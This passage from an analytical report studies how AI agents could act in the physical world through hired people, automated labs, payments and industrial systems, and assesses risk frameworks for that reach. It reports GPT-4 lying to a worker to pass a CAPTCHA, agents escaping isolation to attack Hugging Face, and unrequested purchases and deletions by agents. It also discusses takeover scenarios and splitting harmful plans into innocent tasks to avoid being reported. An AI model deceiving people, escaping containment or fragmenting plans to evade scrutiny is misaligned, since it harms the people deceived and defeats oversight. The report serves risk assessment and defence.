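4. An agent can combine enough of these acts, quickly enough, to have a large effect.

### Hiring people through RentAHuman

People have hired strangers by post and telephone to do physical work for generations. RentAHuman, which launched on 1 February 2026, is unusual because it invites software to do the hiring. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates, do jobs such as making deliveries or taking photographs, and are paid in cryptocurrency. A software agent can search for workers and post tasks through an API or a Model Context Protocol server.

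Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Posters had sent 99 of them through the API or the protocol server. Some of those 99 were probably automated, but a person can use an API too, so this does not prove that an agent wrote any particular listing. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart.

An account called "Clawdia" wanted someone to deliver a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. A system called GroundAssist posted seven listings asking people to phone a public library and send back the answers in machine-readable form. The site's median price was $25 per worker.

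Most of the February listings allowed remote work, so they did not need a person in a particular place. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) studied 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that 48.5 per cent required some physical action. About 37 per cent asked for a photograph as proof. An agent with no sensor at the site needs such proof to tell whether the worker did the job.

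It is much less clear how often anyone does the work. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, since one listing can seek hundreds of workers. Posters had filled between 0.8 and 2.4 per cent of these places, depending on which of Mehta and Deshkumar's inconsistent totals is right. By 31 May, requesters had cancelled more than half of YeckehZaare's 779 listings, and two rival sites had one listing between them. In *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter for Ars Technica describes earning nothing in that time.

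RentAHuman reports more than 776,000 sign-ups from potential workers, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The company's page at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat, but gives no results. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) advises against generalising about abuse on such markets until researchers have repeated the February study on other platforms and at other times.

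An agent could therefore easily advertise a physical task on RentAHuman, but in the first half of 2026 it could not count on anyone completing it. Ordinary couriers and contractors are probably more useful to an agent, because they complete orders from strangers every day.

### Experiments in a remotely operated laboratory

The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks runs a laboratory in Boston where robots carry out experiments that people specify through software. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo connected the model GPT-5 to the laboratory. The goal was a cheaper recipe for making a protein outside living cells, from a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other chemicals.

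GPT-5 designed each batch of recipes for a plastic plate with 384 small wells. A program checked the design against limits on volumes, ingredients and layout. Other software then turned the design into instructions for the robots, which mixed the ingredients, kept them warm and measured how much protein the mixtures produced. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next batch.

The laboratory tested 36,000 recipes in six months. The best one cost $422 per gram of protein, about 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698. The reduction is not all due to GPT-5, because Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract partway through. The record comes from follow-up tests that people ran by hand in small tubes.

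GPT-5 could control physical equipment here, since the robots carried out its designs, but it also depended on people to do some of the work. Ginkgo's staff loaded the ingredients and wrote all the protocols for the machines. When GPT-5 suggested new chemicals in its notes, people bought the ones they could find.

The automatic checks worked well, and only two of 480 plates had a basic design error. The one gap was that the checks did not stop GPT-5 from changing the volume of an ingredient it should have left alone, so the wells on one plate were due to receive more liquid than the experiment allowed. After the robots had run the plate, the team found the fault and added a rule to prevent it.

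This is good evidence that a laboratory can carry out a model's plans. Ginkgo knew who its partner was and set the limits itself, so this doesn't show that a laboratory would do the same for a stranger.

Yudkowsky's story works only if the laboratory does not check its customers closely. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a report from the US think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the most effective point at which to stop someone from engineering a pandemic pathogen. It estimates that about 80 per cent of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. A customer turned away by one supplier can try another, so screening by only a few firms achieves little. The person who receives the vials would also need practical skill, and a lack of it probably held back the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

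### Getting money and trust

In March 2023 OpenAI published a document on the risks of its model GPT-4. It described a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, in which the model tried to get past a CAPTCHA. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

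The researchers helped GPT-4 hire the TaskRabbit worker, although many people thought it had acted alone. They steered it towards TaskRabbit, gave it an account and operated the website for it, because it had no browser. They also concluded that the versions they tested could not yet copy themselves and gather resources without help. But GPT-4 did write the lie, and the lie worked. The test is therefore evidence that a model can win a stranger's trust for a small favour, but weak evidence on whether the GPT-4 of 2023 could have organised the whole job. Agents in 2026 can operate a browser themselves, so they no longer need a person to operate the website for them.

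Larger jobs usually require money and an identity. Banks have to check who their customers are, and an agent has no identity documents. This seriously hinders an agent acting alone, but matters much less if a person or company has already given the agent access to an account. According to JURIST, the agents on RentAHuman usually work for a company or a developer. The AIs Karnofsky describes avoid the problem by having human allies sign contracts and hold property for them.

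Payments also leave a trail. Even bitcoin payments are recorded in a ledger that anyone can read. In June 2021 the US Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid to hackers a month earlier. The fear of being traced deters many people from crime, but it might not deter an agent. Investigators also usually follow the trail only after the work is done.

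The contractor in Mill Lane needed no payment in advance or clever story because the request came from the water company's email address, the contractor had worked for the company before, and the company would probably have to pay for the visit. An agent inside an organisation uses the organisation's credit and reputation in this way. The premise about money and trust is therefore much better supported for an agent that an organisation has already set up than for one that has to start without credit or reputation.

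### Whether people notice and refuse

People often refuse requests that look wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely partly on this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also point out that subjects in tests of AI persuasion have little to lose. In one test, the most they could lose was a £20 bonus, which would go to charity. A model that persuades people under those conditions may still be unable to talk someone into doing something dangerous.

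This is a fair criticism of the tests. But a hired worker usually does the job for the money, so the agent doesn't have to overcome the worker's motives if it can hide what the job is for.

Some posters on RentAHuman barely disguised suspicious requests. One listing offered $60 an hour to someone who would pose as another person in job interviews and daily meetings, and a related listing attracted 72 applications. Another asked for help with one-time passwords, the codes that protect accounts, and attracted 79. Applicants may not have gone on to do the work, and some may have only skimmed the listing, but the suspicious wording clearly did not put everyone off.

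Workers also could not reliably tell who was hiring them. The site recorded the poster as human for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through the API or the protocol server.

Simple filters would catch the crudest listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules, such as flagging any mention of creating accounts in bulk. Together the rules flagged 52 listings, only one by mistake. They wrote the rules after studying the same listings, so the filter would probably do worse on new ones, and a poster could reword a listing to avoid being flagged. RentAHuman had no such filter at the time.

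A harmful plan is much harder to catch when each part looks harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing attack, in which a criminal uses AI to find a company's employees, collect personal details and write a persuasive email. Each task is innocent on its own, and only the person combining them knows the purpose. They argue that training a model to refuse misuse will therefore not work well, because the model lacks this context. A courier who delivers one parcel lacks it too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that marketplaces need filters that judge combinations of tasks. A marketplace could compare all the tasks from one customer, but it would not see what that customer ordered elsewhere.

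Suppose an agent has to ask 100 people for help with a plan, and each independently has a one in 20 chance of reporting the request. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the agent splits the plan into tasks so innocent-looking that each person has only a one in 10,000 chance of reporting them, the chance that nobody does is about 99 per cent. An agent would find it very hard to recruit many people for an openly harmful plan, but might easily recruit them for one that it could split into ordinary errands. Nobody has measured how many dangerous plans an agent could split up this way.

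### Speed and scale

Karnofsky bases his case for large numbers of AIs on the computing needed to train and run them. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The training computation would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computers that trained the AI could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That would equal between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could then earn money to rent more computers. The training and running figures are rough assumptions, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for an AI that arrives around 2036.

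Many copies could plan and write messages very quickly, but the physical work would not speed up to match. A million copies could email every contractor in the county within a minute, but the number of vans in the county would still limit how fast the contractors could work.

Automated laboratories shorten the delay between one experiment and the next, though OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) presents them as a way to remove it. In Ginkgo's laboratory, most plates had to stay warm for 20 hours however fast GPT-5 designed them, and some waited up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy.

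Delay gives people time to stop a plan, as long as someone is checking for problems. A supplier will probably call to ask why if the agent orders a hundred deliveries of chlorine, but if the agent orders one unusual item from each of a hundred suppliers, the water company may not notice until the invoices arrive.

None of the RentAHuman listings or laboratory experiments produced anything close to a large physical effect. They support the claim that strangers will do physical work on request, and they show that some people will apply for suspicious jobs. The claim that an agent could combine such jobs to cause a catastrophe is extrapolated from what models and people can do separately.

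### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that arguments like Karnofsky's move too quickly from capability to power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. A system can become far more capable without gaining power if people and institutions do not give it any. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, later described "a long causal chain" between increases in capability and effects on society.

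Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. People who worry about superintelligence expect AI to gain power as a result, so they concentrate on making sure it would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining that power. They recommend ordinary controls such as minimal permissions, audits and equipment that fails safely, and would screen purchases to address the risk of bioweapons. They also expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable on less important ones.

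The distinction exposes a gap in the argument. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies measures capability, but not how many landlords would rent to them or how many banks would open accounts for them. Karnofsky replies that a large enough population of AIs would probably find some way, for example by deceiving or threatening people, or by sincerely promising to treat their helpers better once the AIs are in charge. He makes the same reply to the objection that people could switch the servers off, since human allies could house other servers in buildings that look like ordinary businesses. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether enough people would cooperate.

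Narayanan and Kapoor assume that an organisation decides, step by step, how much an AI may control. Human relays weaken that assumption. Nobody at the water company decided to let the customer-desk agent close valves. The company gave the agent an email account, which seemed harmless, and the contractor assumed that someone had approved the agent's request.

Their remedy still works well here. If contractors must call the control room before closing any valve, the mistaken email does no damage, even if the model that wrote it is very persuasive.

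### Stopping equipment by cutting off information

People also shut down working equipment when they lose the information they need to run it safely.

On 7 May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a computer. The company's pipeline carried nearly half of the fuel for the US East Coast. Hackers had entered the company's business network with a password for an old remote-access account and had locked some of its data. Investigators found no sign that the hackers had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company had shut down all 5,500 miles of the pipeline within about an hour because it feared the attack would spread.

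Colonial began to restart the pipeline five days later. By then thousands of filling stations had run out of petrol. The hackers had changed only data, but Colonial's staff stopped the fuel, and drivers worried by the news made the shortage worse by rushing to fill their tanks.

The US flight grounding of 13 November 2026 involved no attacker. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said in *Nationwide Ground Stop* that a technical problem at about 3:30 that afternoon led it to halt flights "out of an abundance of caution". Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S*, quote an earlier statement that several control centres had communication problems. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had caused a reboot and then a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*,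 2026).

The stop lasted about five hours, although the aircraft and runways were in working order throughout. It led to thousands of cancellations, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The White House saw no sign of a "nefarious act", and the Associated Press reported that the government had no evidence of a cyberattack. Officials blamed ageing equipment, according to CBS News' *Flights expected to return to normal by Sunday night* (2026).

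The previous nationwide stop, in January 2023, came after a system that sends safety notices to pilots failed. The FAA's early review found that contractors had accidentally deleted files while repairing a database. Deleting files and updating a network are both non-binding writes, and an agent that maintains such systems could make the same mistakes.

The physical effect of cutting off information depends on how operators respond to losing it. Alpena Township's water kept flowing without remote monitoring, but air traffic controllers keep aircraft on the ground if they may be unable to talk to the pilots, because takeoff would be unsafe.

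An agent that can only delete or block data might be able to halt an airline or a pipeline, but it could not choose what the equipment did next. To control the equipment through people, it would have to make them believe false information, such as a tank reading that leads an operator to start a pump.

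## Which grade matters for which risk

People who assess agents often assume that risk rises with the grade of reach, so that an agent that only reads is the safest, one that can make transactions is riskier, and one that controls equipment is the most dangerous. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) builds the lower part of this ranking into a scoring sheet for companies. Under "action authority", a read-only or advisory agent scores 1, one that creates or changes content scores 2, and one with full authority to execute transactions scores 3.

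The ranking fits typical cases. At the water company, a mistaken look-up usually does no harm, a mistaken chlorine order costs money, and a mistaken pump command can flood a street. But it fits other cases badly, since an agent that can read every customer's address and payment history could do more harm than one that can switch a garden fountain on and off.

Liu and colleagues also treat action authority as only one of twelve dimensions, and they separately score the sensitivity of the data and the routes by which it can leave. A single 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier, so a read-only agent with access to regulated data is in the same tier as one with full payment authority. This rule keeps averaging from hiding a serious risk, since an agent with eleven scores of 1 and one score of 3 would average only about 1.17.

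Risk ratings of real tasks do not follow the ranking closely. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude estimated the risk of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, on a scale from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm possible). Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8, retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and making autonomous cryptocurrency trades averaged 2.2. These scores are a model's guesses, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, the equipment task scored highest of the three, and the reading task scored well above trading.

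### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's efficacy by both how much of its environment it can change and what kind of environment that is. In a simulated environment, such as a game, the effects stay inside the simulation. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output, make decisions or act. In a physical environment, it affects material objects without a person in between.

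| Degree of impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained (small, local, temporary changes) | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate (substantial, lasting changes) | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive (close to full control) | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is rated E.1, and a Waymo self-driving car is rated E.4. The physical column has the highest score in every row except the top one, but an agent with comprehensive influence over people scores the same as one with intermediate control of machinery.

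The top row is harder to accept because it scores every observation-only system zero, on the ground that such a system has no direct causal influence. If the water company's operators always follow an agent's morning advice on which pumps to run, the agent largely determines the water levels, even though it has read-only access to the sensors. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. These self-reports do not prove that the advice changed what people did, but they make a score of zero for an adviser hard to defend.

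The mediated column partly resolves this objection. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score ChatGPT-3.5 at E.2 because its answers could influence people's thinking and decisions, even though it could not act online. By the same reasoning, the morning adviser would score at least E.2, and perhaps E.4 if the operators followed everything it recommended. The zero would then apply only to a system whose output nobody acts on, such as a monitor that writes to an unread log.

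The objection still holds in two practical respects. An assessor who sees only read-only tools may choose "observation only", because a list of tools does not show who relies on the agent's answers. The matrix also places a mediated agent one level below a physical agent with the same degree of impact. That is reasonable when a person might refuse, but too lenient if the operator approves everything.

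Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring an agent's "empowerment", its capacity to influence what it will later sense, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores below 0.33 count as constrained impact, and scores of 0.67 or more count as comprehensive impact. If the operators follow the agent's morning advice and it later reads the tank levels, its recommendations change its own readings, so its empowerment is above zero. If it never sees the results, its empowerment is zero even though the operators still follow its advice. The measure therefore captures control with feedback better than one-off influence, such as a single persuasive email.

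Transactions don't clearly fit any column of the matrix. An automatic bank transfer has a real effect without anyone having to interpret it, but it moves no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools as mainly mediated but able to affect the world more directly through API calls, and they rate it E.3. The matrix is therefore more useful for comparing advice with control of equipment than for placing a payment between them.

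### Twelve classes of action

Banks need finer distinctions among transactions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility. Hsu was formerly Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The last column of the table adds the nearest grade of reach for each class.

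| Class | Example | Reversibility | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Not applicable | Reading |
| A2 Analyse | Run a simulation | Not applicable | None |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Full | None |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest how to settle a case | Full | None |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible | Non-binding write |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partial | Usually a non-binding write |
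| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse | Depends on the message |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partial | Transacting |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible | Transacting |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a return | Irreversible, with legal effect | Transacting |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and amplifies risk | Non-binding write |
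| A12 Delegate | Create other agents | Amplifies risk | Non-binding write |

Hsu and colleagues put changes to permissions and the creation of other agents above every payment, because such changes can extend what an agent can do next. Their order therefore differs from that of the three grades. It also doesn't follow reversibility exactly, since notifying a customer is harder to undo than blocking a card but sits one class lower. They include no class for moving equipment, which few bank agents do.

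On the action scale alone, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous read-only agent as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. One careless click sends the money, while the read-only agent changes nothing however long it runs unsupervised. They also classify an agent as more autonomous than its settings imply if the logs show that reviewers approve by reflex. They suggest testing reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong proposal to see who catches it.

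However, the comparison depends heavily on a footnote that excludes data leakage and theft through security weaknesses from the framework, which leaves out one of the main harms a read-only agent can do. Hsu and colleagues partly make up for this with a separate "data authority" rating for the sensitivity of what an agent can access. They accept that access to sensitive data can materially raise a read-only agent's risk, which a bank would miss if it looked only at the action class.

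Classifying agents individually can also understate what they can do as a group. One agent might retrieve an invoice, another prepare the payment and a third submit it. Hsu and colleagues therefore also record the combined action, which no single agent could perform.

### Whether risk is moving from information to equipment

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that AI risk is shifting from information to operations and physical equipment. Early harms came mostly from biased classifications, toxic language and confident falsehoods. If a chatbot gives the wrong location for a file, it misinforms its user, but an agent that makes the same mistake may delete the wrong file. Once a model can make payments or operate machinery, its errors take effect whether or not anyone believes them.

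Perez also analysed the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, independently coded 1,400 incidents from 2003 to 2026, and Perez resolved disagreements under rules fixed in advance. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 incidents, but only 120 of those involved agentic systems, which pursued an objective over several steps with little supervision. About two-thirds of the 120 (81) involved physical harm, but these were less than 7 per cent of the 1,213. Most recorded incidents still concerned information, such as deepfakes and defamation.

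These totals cannot show a migration, because they pool more than twenty years of incidents. The two-thirds figure is also weak evidence about office software, since Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agentic. Among 30 agentic incidents in which the technology to stop the system was missing, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and 6 involved software agents. The claim is more convincing as a forecast. Developers are installing far more tools that can act, as Stein's download figures show, and some of those tools will control equipment.

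Software can also lead to physical harm without controlling physical equipment. Perez found 51 incidents of physical harm in which the missing element was the technology to stop the system. Chatbots and similar systems accounted for 18 of them, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice, and an assessor who considered physical harm only for the actuating grade would have missed all of these.

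### Five limits on the damage

The grade shows what kind of effect an agent can have, but the size of the harm depends on other factors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility to their matrix. Detectability and the need for human cooperation also matter for the risks below.

- Reversibility is whether someone can undo the effect, and at what cost.
- Speed is how fast the harm builds up compared with how fast people can respond.
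- Scale is how many people, accounts or machines the agent can affect.
- Detectability is whether anyone can notice the problem in time.
- Need for human cooperation is whether the harm requires help from someone who might refuse.

A purchasing agent that wastes £50 a minute for eight hours loses £24,000, or £2,400 if the suppliers take back nine-tenths of the goods for a full refund. An agent that sends 50,000 customer records to a thief may finish within a minute, and nobody can undo the disclosure. The purchasing agent has the higher grade, but its owner has more time to notice the problem and a better chance of repairing the damage.

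Perez's data suggest that the obstacles to stopping a system also differ by type of harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. Among those where a stop was possible but absent, legal or institutional authority was missing in 92 per cent of economic cases but only 20 per cent of physical ones. In the other physical cases, the technology to stop the system in time did not exist. The contrast is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because AI-generated content spread through online platforms counted as a legal gap under Perez's rules even where reliable screening was not technically possible.

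### Seven risks compared

In the table below, a grade is necessary if the agent could not contribute to the harm without it. It is sufficient if an agent with that grade could cause the harm in ordinary conditions, even if a safeguard might prevent it. Every agent is assumed to be able to show text to its user, so "none" means that text alone may be enough to contribute to the harm.

| Risk | Necessary reach | Sufficient reach | Main limits on the damage |
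|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and disclosure | Reading | Reading, if the output reaches someone who will misuse it | Scale and detectability; disclosure is rarely reversible |
| Weapons knowledge | None | None by itself | Need for skilled people and materials |
| Fraud | None | Transacting, or a message if the victim pays | Reversibility, detectability and the victim's cooperation |
| Market instability | None, if enough investors follow the advice | Transacting, with enough money | Scale, and the speed of trading halts |
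| Sabotage | A write to disrupt a service; actuating to direct equipment unaided | Actuating, where interlocks and physical limits allow | Speed and detectability |
| Accidents | None | Any grade, for its own kind of accident | Speed and reversibility |
| An AI system gaining power | A write, or people who act on its output | Contested | Detectability and human cooperation |

### Surveillance and weapons knowledge

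Once a spy has access to information, espionage requires only the ability to read it, but getting access may require more. Liu and colleagues recount that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic called GTG-1002, manipulated Claude Code into conducting espionage against roughly 30 targets. The agent carried out about 80 to 90 per cent of the attack by itself. It didn't need to make transactions or control physical equipment, but it could run code, which goes well beyond read-only access.

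Reading is also the easiest grade to scale up. A person who spent one minute on each of a million customer files would need more than eight working years. An agent, or many copies of it, could finish far sooner. Clerks asked to carry out surveillance might also refuse or report it, so an operator who uses agents instead faces fewer people who could object. Blocking data from leaving the system does not help here, because the operator is the one who wants the information.

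A model may not need even the reading grade to provide weapons knowledge, since it can answer from its training. Making a weapon also takes practical skill, however, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from models on its core tasks. If an agent also controlled an automated laboratory, it could supply some of the skill that a novice lacks. The laboratory's checks on its customers and their experiments would then matter more than the agent's access to documents.

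Information could contribute to a pandemic, which could kill more people than any flood. If an outbreak would kill ten million people, an answer that raised its probability by one in a million would add ten expected deaths, even though the answer would almost certainly lead to nothing. A grade can therefore be insufficient to cause a harm by itself and still account for much of the expected damage.

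### Fraud and market instability

Most fraud works by getting the victim to pay, so an agent may not need the transacting grade to commit it. Being able to send messages may be enough. Such a fraud can be harder to reverse than one in which an agent uses a stolen login, because payment laws usually protect customers best when they did not authorise the payment, and a deceived customer did authorise it. The transacting grade matters more when nobody has to be persuaded, as when a planted instruction makes a company's own agent pay a false invoice.

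An agent can disturb a whole market by trading only if it has a great deal of money or if many other agents make the same trade at once. Knight Capital's software made millions of unwanted trades, but Knight itself bore most of the loss.

Assistants that only give advice could have the same effect. If a million people with £5,000 each in the same fund used the same assistant, and a tenth of them followed its advice to sell, they would place £500 million of sell orders. Some would hesitate or act late, which would spread the orders out. An agent with permission to trade for them would remove that delay, so in this case the higher grade speeds up an effect that advice could already have.

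### Sabotage and accidents

The actuating grade matters most clearly for sabotage, though a saboteur who only wants to disrupt a service can often do so by locking or deleting data, as the Colonial Pipeline shutdown showed. Opening a valve at a particular moment requires controlling the valve or deceiving its operator. Even control may not be enough to cause serious damage. At the Norwegian dam, the hackers opened the valves fully, but the river carried the water away.

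Accidents can happen at every grade. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The playbook classes this and the database deletion by Replit's agent as "deviation", its term for failures that cause limited harm and are easy to contain.

Physical accidents support the usual ranking best, because the harm can be done before anyone reacts. Perez describes two from 2016. A security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and minor bruises, and then resumed its patrol. Weeks earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had driven under a lorry that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, killing the driver. Both systems controlled their own movement, so the machines' weight and speed, not their grade,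 explain why one collision was so much worse.

### An AI system gaining power

An AI system could try to gain power against its operators' wishes by extending its own access. Perez recounts that in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, so the agents did not keep what they had gained. The incident is evidence that agents can get far beyond their permitted reach without making payments or controlling machinery. It is not evidence that they sought power for its own sake, because investigators thought they mainly wanted to understand the program that was scoring them.

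The incident supports Hsu and colleagues' decision to rank changes to access above payments. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might also gain access by manipulating users into granting them more tools and permissions, so an agent could start with only the ability to converse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats an agent's permissions and the importance of the systems it works with as separate influences on how severe a loss of control could be. Stix and colleagues count AI research among the high-stakes settings, alongside the military and critical infrastructure. An agent that can edit the code used to train its successors might therefore deserve closer supervision than one that can open a warehouse door.

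The table's most disputed entry concerns whether a system would eventually need the actuating grade. RAND, an American research organisation, studied how AI might cause human extinction. According to The Sociable's summary, the system would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, integration with key cyber-physical systems (computers that run equipment), the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could order people to build and use weapons.

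That reply is plausible for a system that already has control, but it assumes the step that the four-premise argument about human relays has to establish. It also doesn't remove the need for maintenance. A system that depended on people to run power stations and replace broken computers would need those people until machines took over the work. Human relays might therefore be enough for gaining power, but surviving without people would require extensive control of equipment.

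A system might acquire that control late and all at once. In separate work on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it expects existing security practices, if properly applied, to reduce the risk. An agent that could change such an update would begin with only a non-binding write, then gain the actuating grade on every robot that installed the new version.

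## Why the number of connected systems misstates leverage

An agent's leverage is how large and lasting an effect it can produce through its reach. People often judge it by the number of systems the agent can connect to, because connections are easy to count. That number overstates leverage if many of the connections are fake or weak, and understates it if one of them leads to thousands of other machines. The number also depends on what people choose to count.

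### Devices, addresses, services and accounts

Suppose the water company's control-room agent has one tool, which uses one account on a supervisory system that runs 40 pumps. An assessor could count one tool, one account or 40 devices. If the company gives each pump its own password, the number of accounts rises to 40, but the agent can do nothing new. Counts of software tools have the same problem. Stein's results depended on whether one counted published tools or downloads. A browser also counts as one tool, however many sites it opens.

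Scans of industrial equipment show how much the choice matters. Companies such as Censys and Shodan regularly send messages to addresses across the internet and record the replies. Researchers search these records for equipment that runs factories, power stations and waterworks. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) looked for addresses that use any of 17 industrial protocols, the rules controllers and sensors follow to exchange messages.

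Each internet address has thousands of numbered ports, and a given protocol normally uses a particular one. Some earlier researchers counted every address where the right port was open, but unrelated services often use the same port numbers. Mladenov and colleagues counted an address only if it completed an exchange in the industrial protocol. Counting open ports would have given them about 23 times as many hosts. In an earlier study they summarise, Wu and colleagues found 270,283 hosts by port number, but only 106,382 of them responded like industrial equipment.

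Narrower searches give smaller totals. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) searched Shodan for 15 protocols. *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* (Duque Anton, Fraunholz and colleagues, 2021) searched Shodan for five series of controllers from different manufacturers.

| What the researchers counted | Total | Source |
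|---|---|---|
| Addresses with a suitable port open | Roughly 3 million | Implied by Mladenov and colleagues |
| Industrial services that answered, April 2024 | About 153,000 | Sum of Mladenov and colleagues' figures for each protocol |
| Addresses that answered, April 2024 | About 140,000 | Mladenov and colleagues |
| The same addresses without suspected decoys | About 120,000 | Mladenov and colleagues |
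| Devices using 15 protocols | 68,243 | Rodda and Mavroudis |
| Controllers in five product series | Over 13,000 | Duque Anton and colleagues |

The number of services is higher than the number of addresses because some addresses respond in two or more protocols. The number of addresses can also differ from the number of devices, because a router can let a whole site share one address, and a device that changes its address between scans may appear twice.

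None of these totals covers every industrial controller in the world. Duque Anton and colleagues expected to miss many, since operators are not supposed to connect controllers to the internet at all.

### Decoys and duplicates

Some of the industrial controllers that appear in these scans are decoys, known as honeypots, which security researchers and companies run to watch how attackers behave. An intruder who takes over a decoy controls no machinery and may alert its owner.

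Mladenov and colleagues looked for several signs that a host was a decoy. Some decoys still had the factory name or serial number that comes with the decoy software. Others were in commercial data centres, where few people would install a pump controller. Some had more than 30 open ports, while 89 per cent of all hosts had ten or fewer. Based on these signs, about 15 per cent of the hosts were probably decoys in April 2024 and about 25 per cent in January 2025.

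The share of fake hosts varied widely between protocols. In April 2024 it was about 8 per cent for Modbus, the most common protocol, and 92 per cent (476 of 517 hosts) for ProConOS, a system for running controllers. Counting all 517 as real would have overstated the number of exposed ProConOS controllers more than twelvefold.

The method passed a few checks. Mladenov and colleagues set up two decoys, and the method identified both. A large energy company in northern Europe confirmed that a device the researchers had classed as real was real, and that it was online by accident. These are very few checks for 140,000 addresses. About a third of the suspected decoys in April 2024 were low-confidence cases, so some may be real equipment. A well-made decoy might also show none of the signs the method looks for.

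Other researchers have found decoys just as hard to identify. In *Time-to-Lie*, Williams, Edwards and Gardiner (2024) began with 9,132 search results that looked like industrial devices. Removing duplicates left 8,410, of which they could test 5,141. Their test uses a number in each internet message that limits how many machines can pass it on. Different kinds of device set this number to different starting values, so a decoy running on an ordinary computer may use the wrong one. This test and an existing one disagreed about 1,958 devices, so the number of real controllers depends heavily on which test one trusts.

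Shodan also labels some devices as decoys, but Rodda and Mavroudis treat the number it labels as a minimum because the labels seem to rely on known decoy software. Duque Anton and colleagues could not filter decoys out of their count.

### Real connections with little effect

An agent connected to real equipment may only be able to read data from it. In April 2024 Mladenov and colleagues found about 5,400 apparently real hosts that use a protocol for gauges measuring the fuel or water in tanks. Rodda and Mavroudis included a protocol that ships' navigation sensors use. Such readings could help a thief or a spy, but access to a gauge doesn't let an agent pump fuel. A scan shows that a device responds, but usually doesn't show which commands it would accept from an unknown sender.

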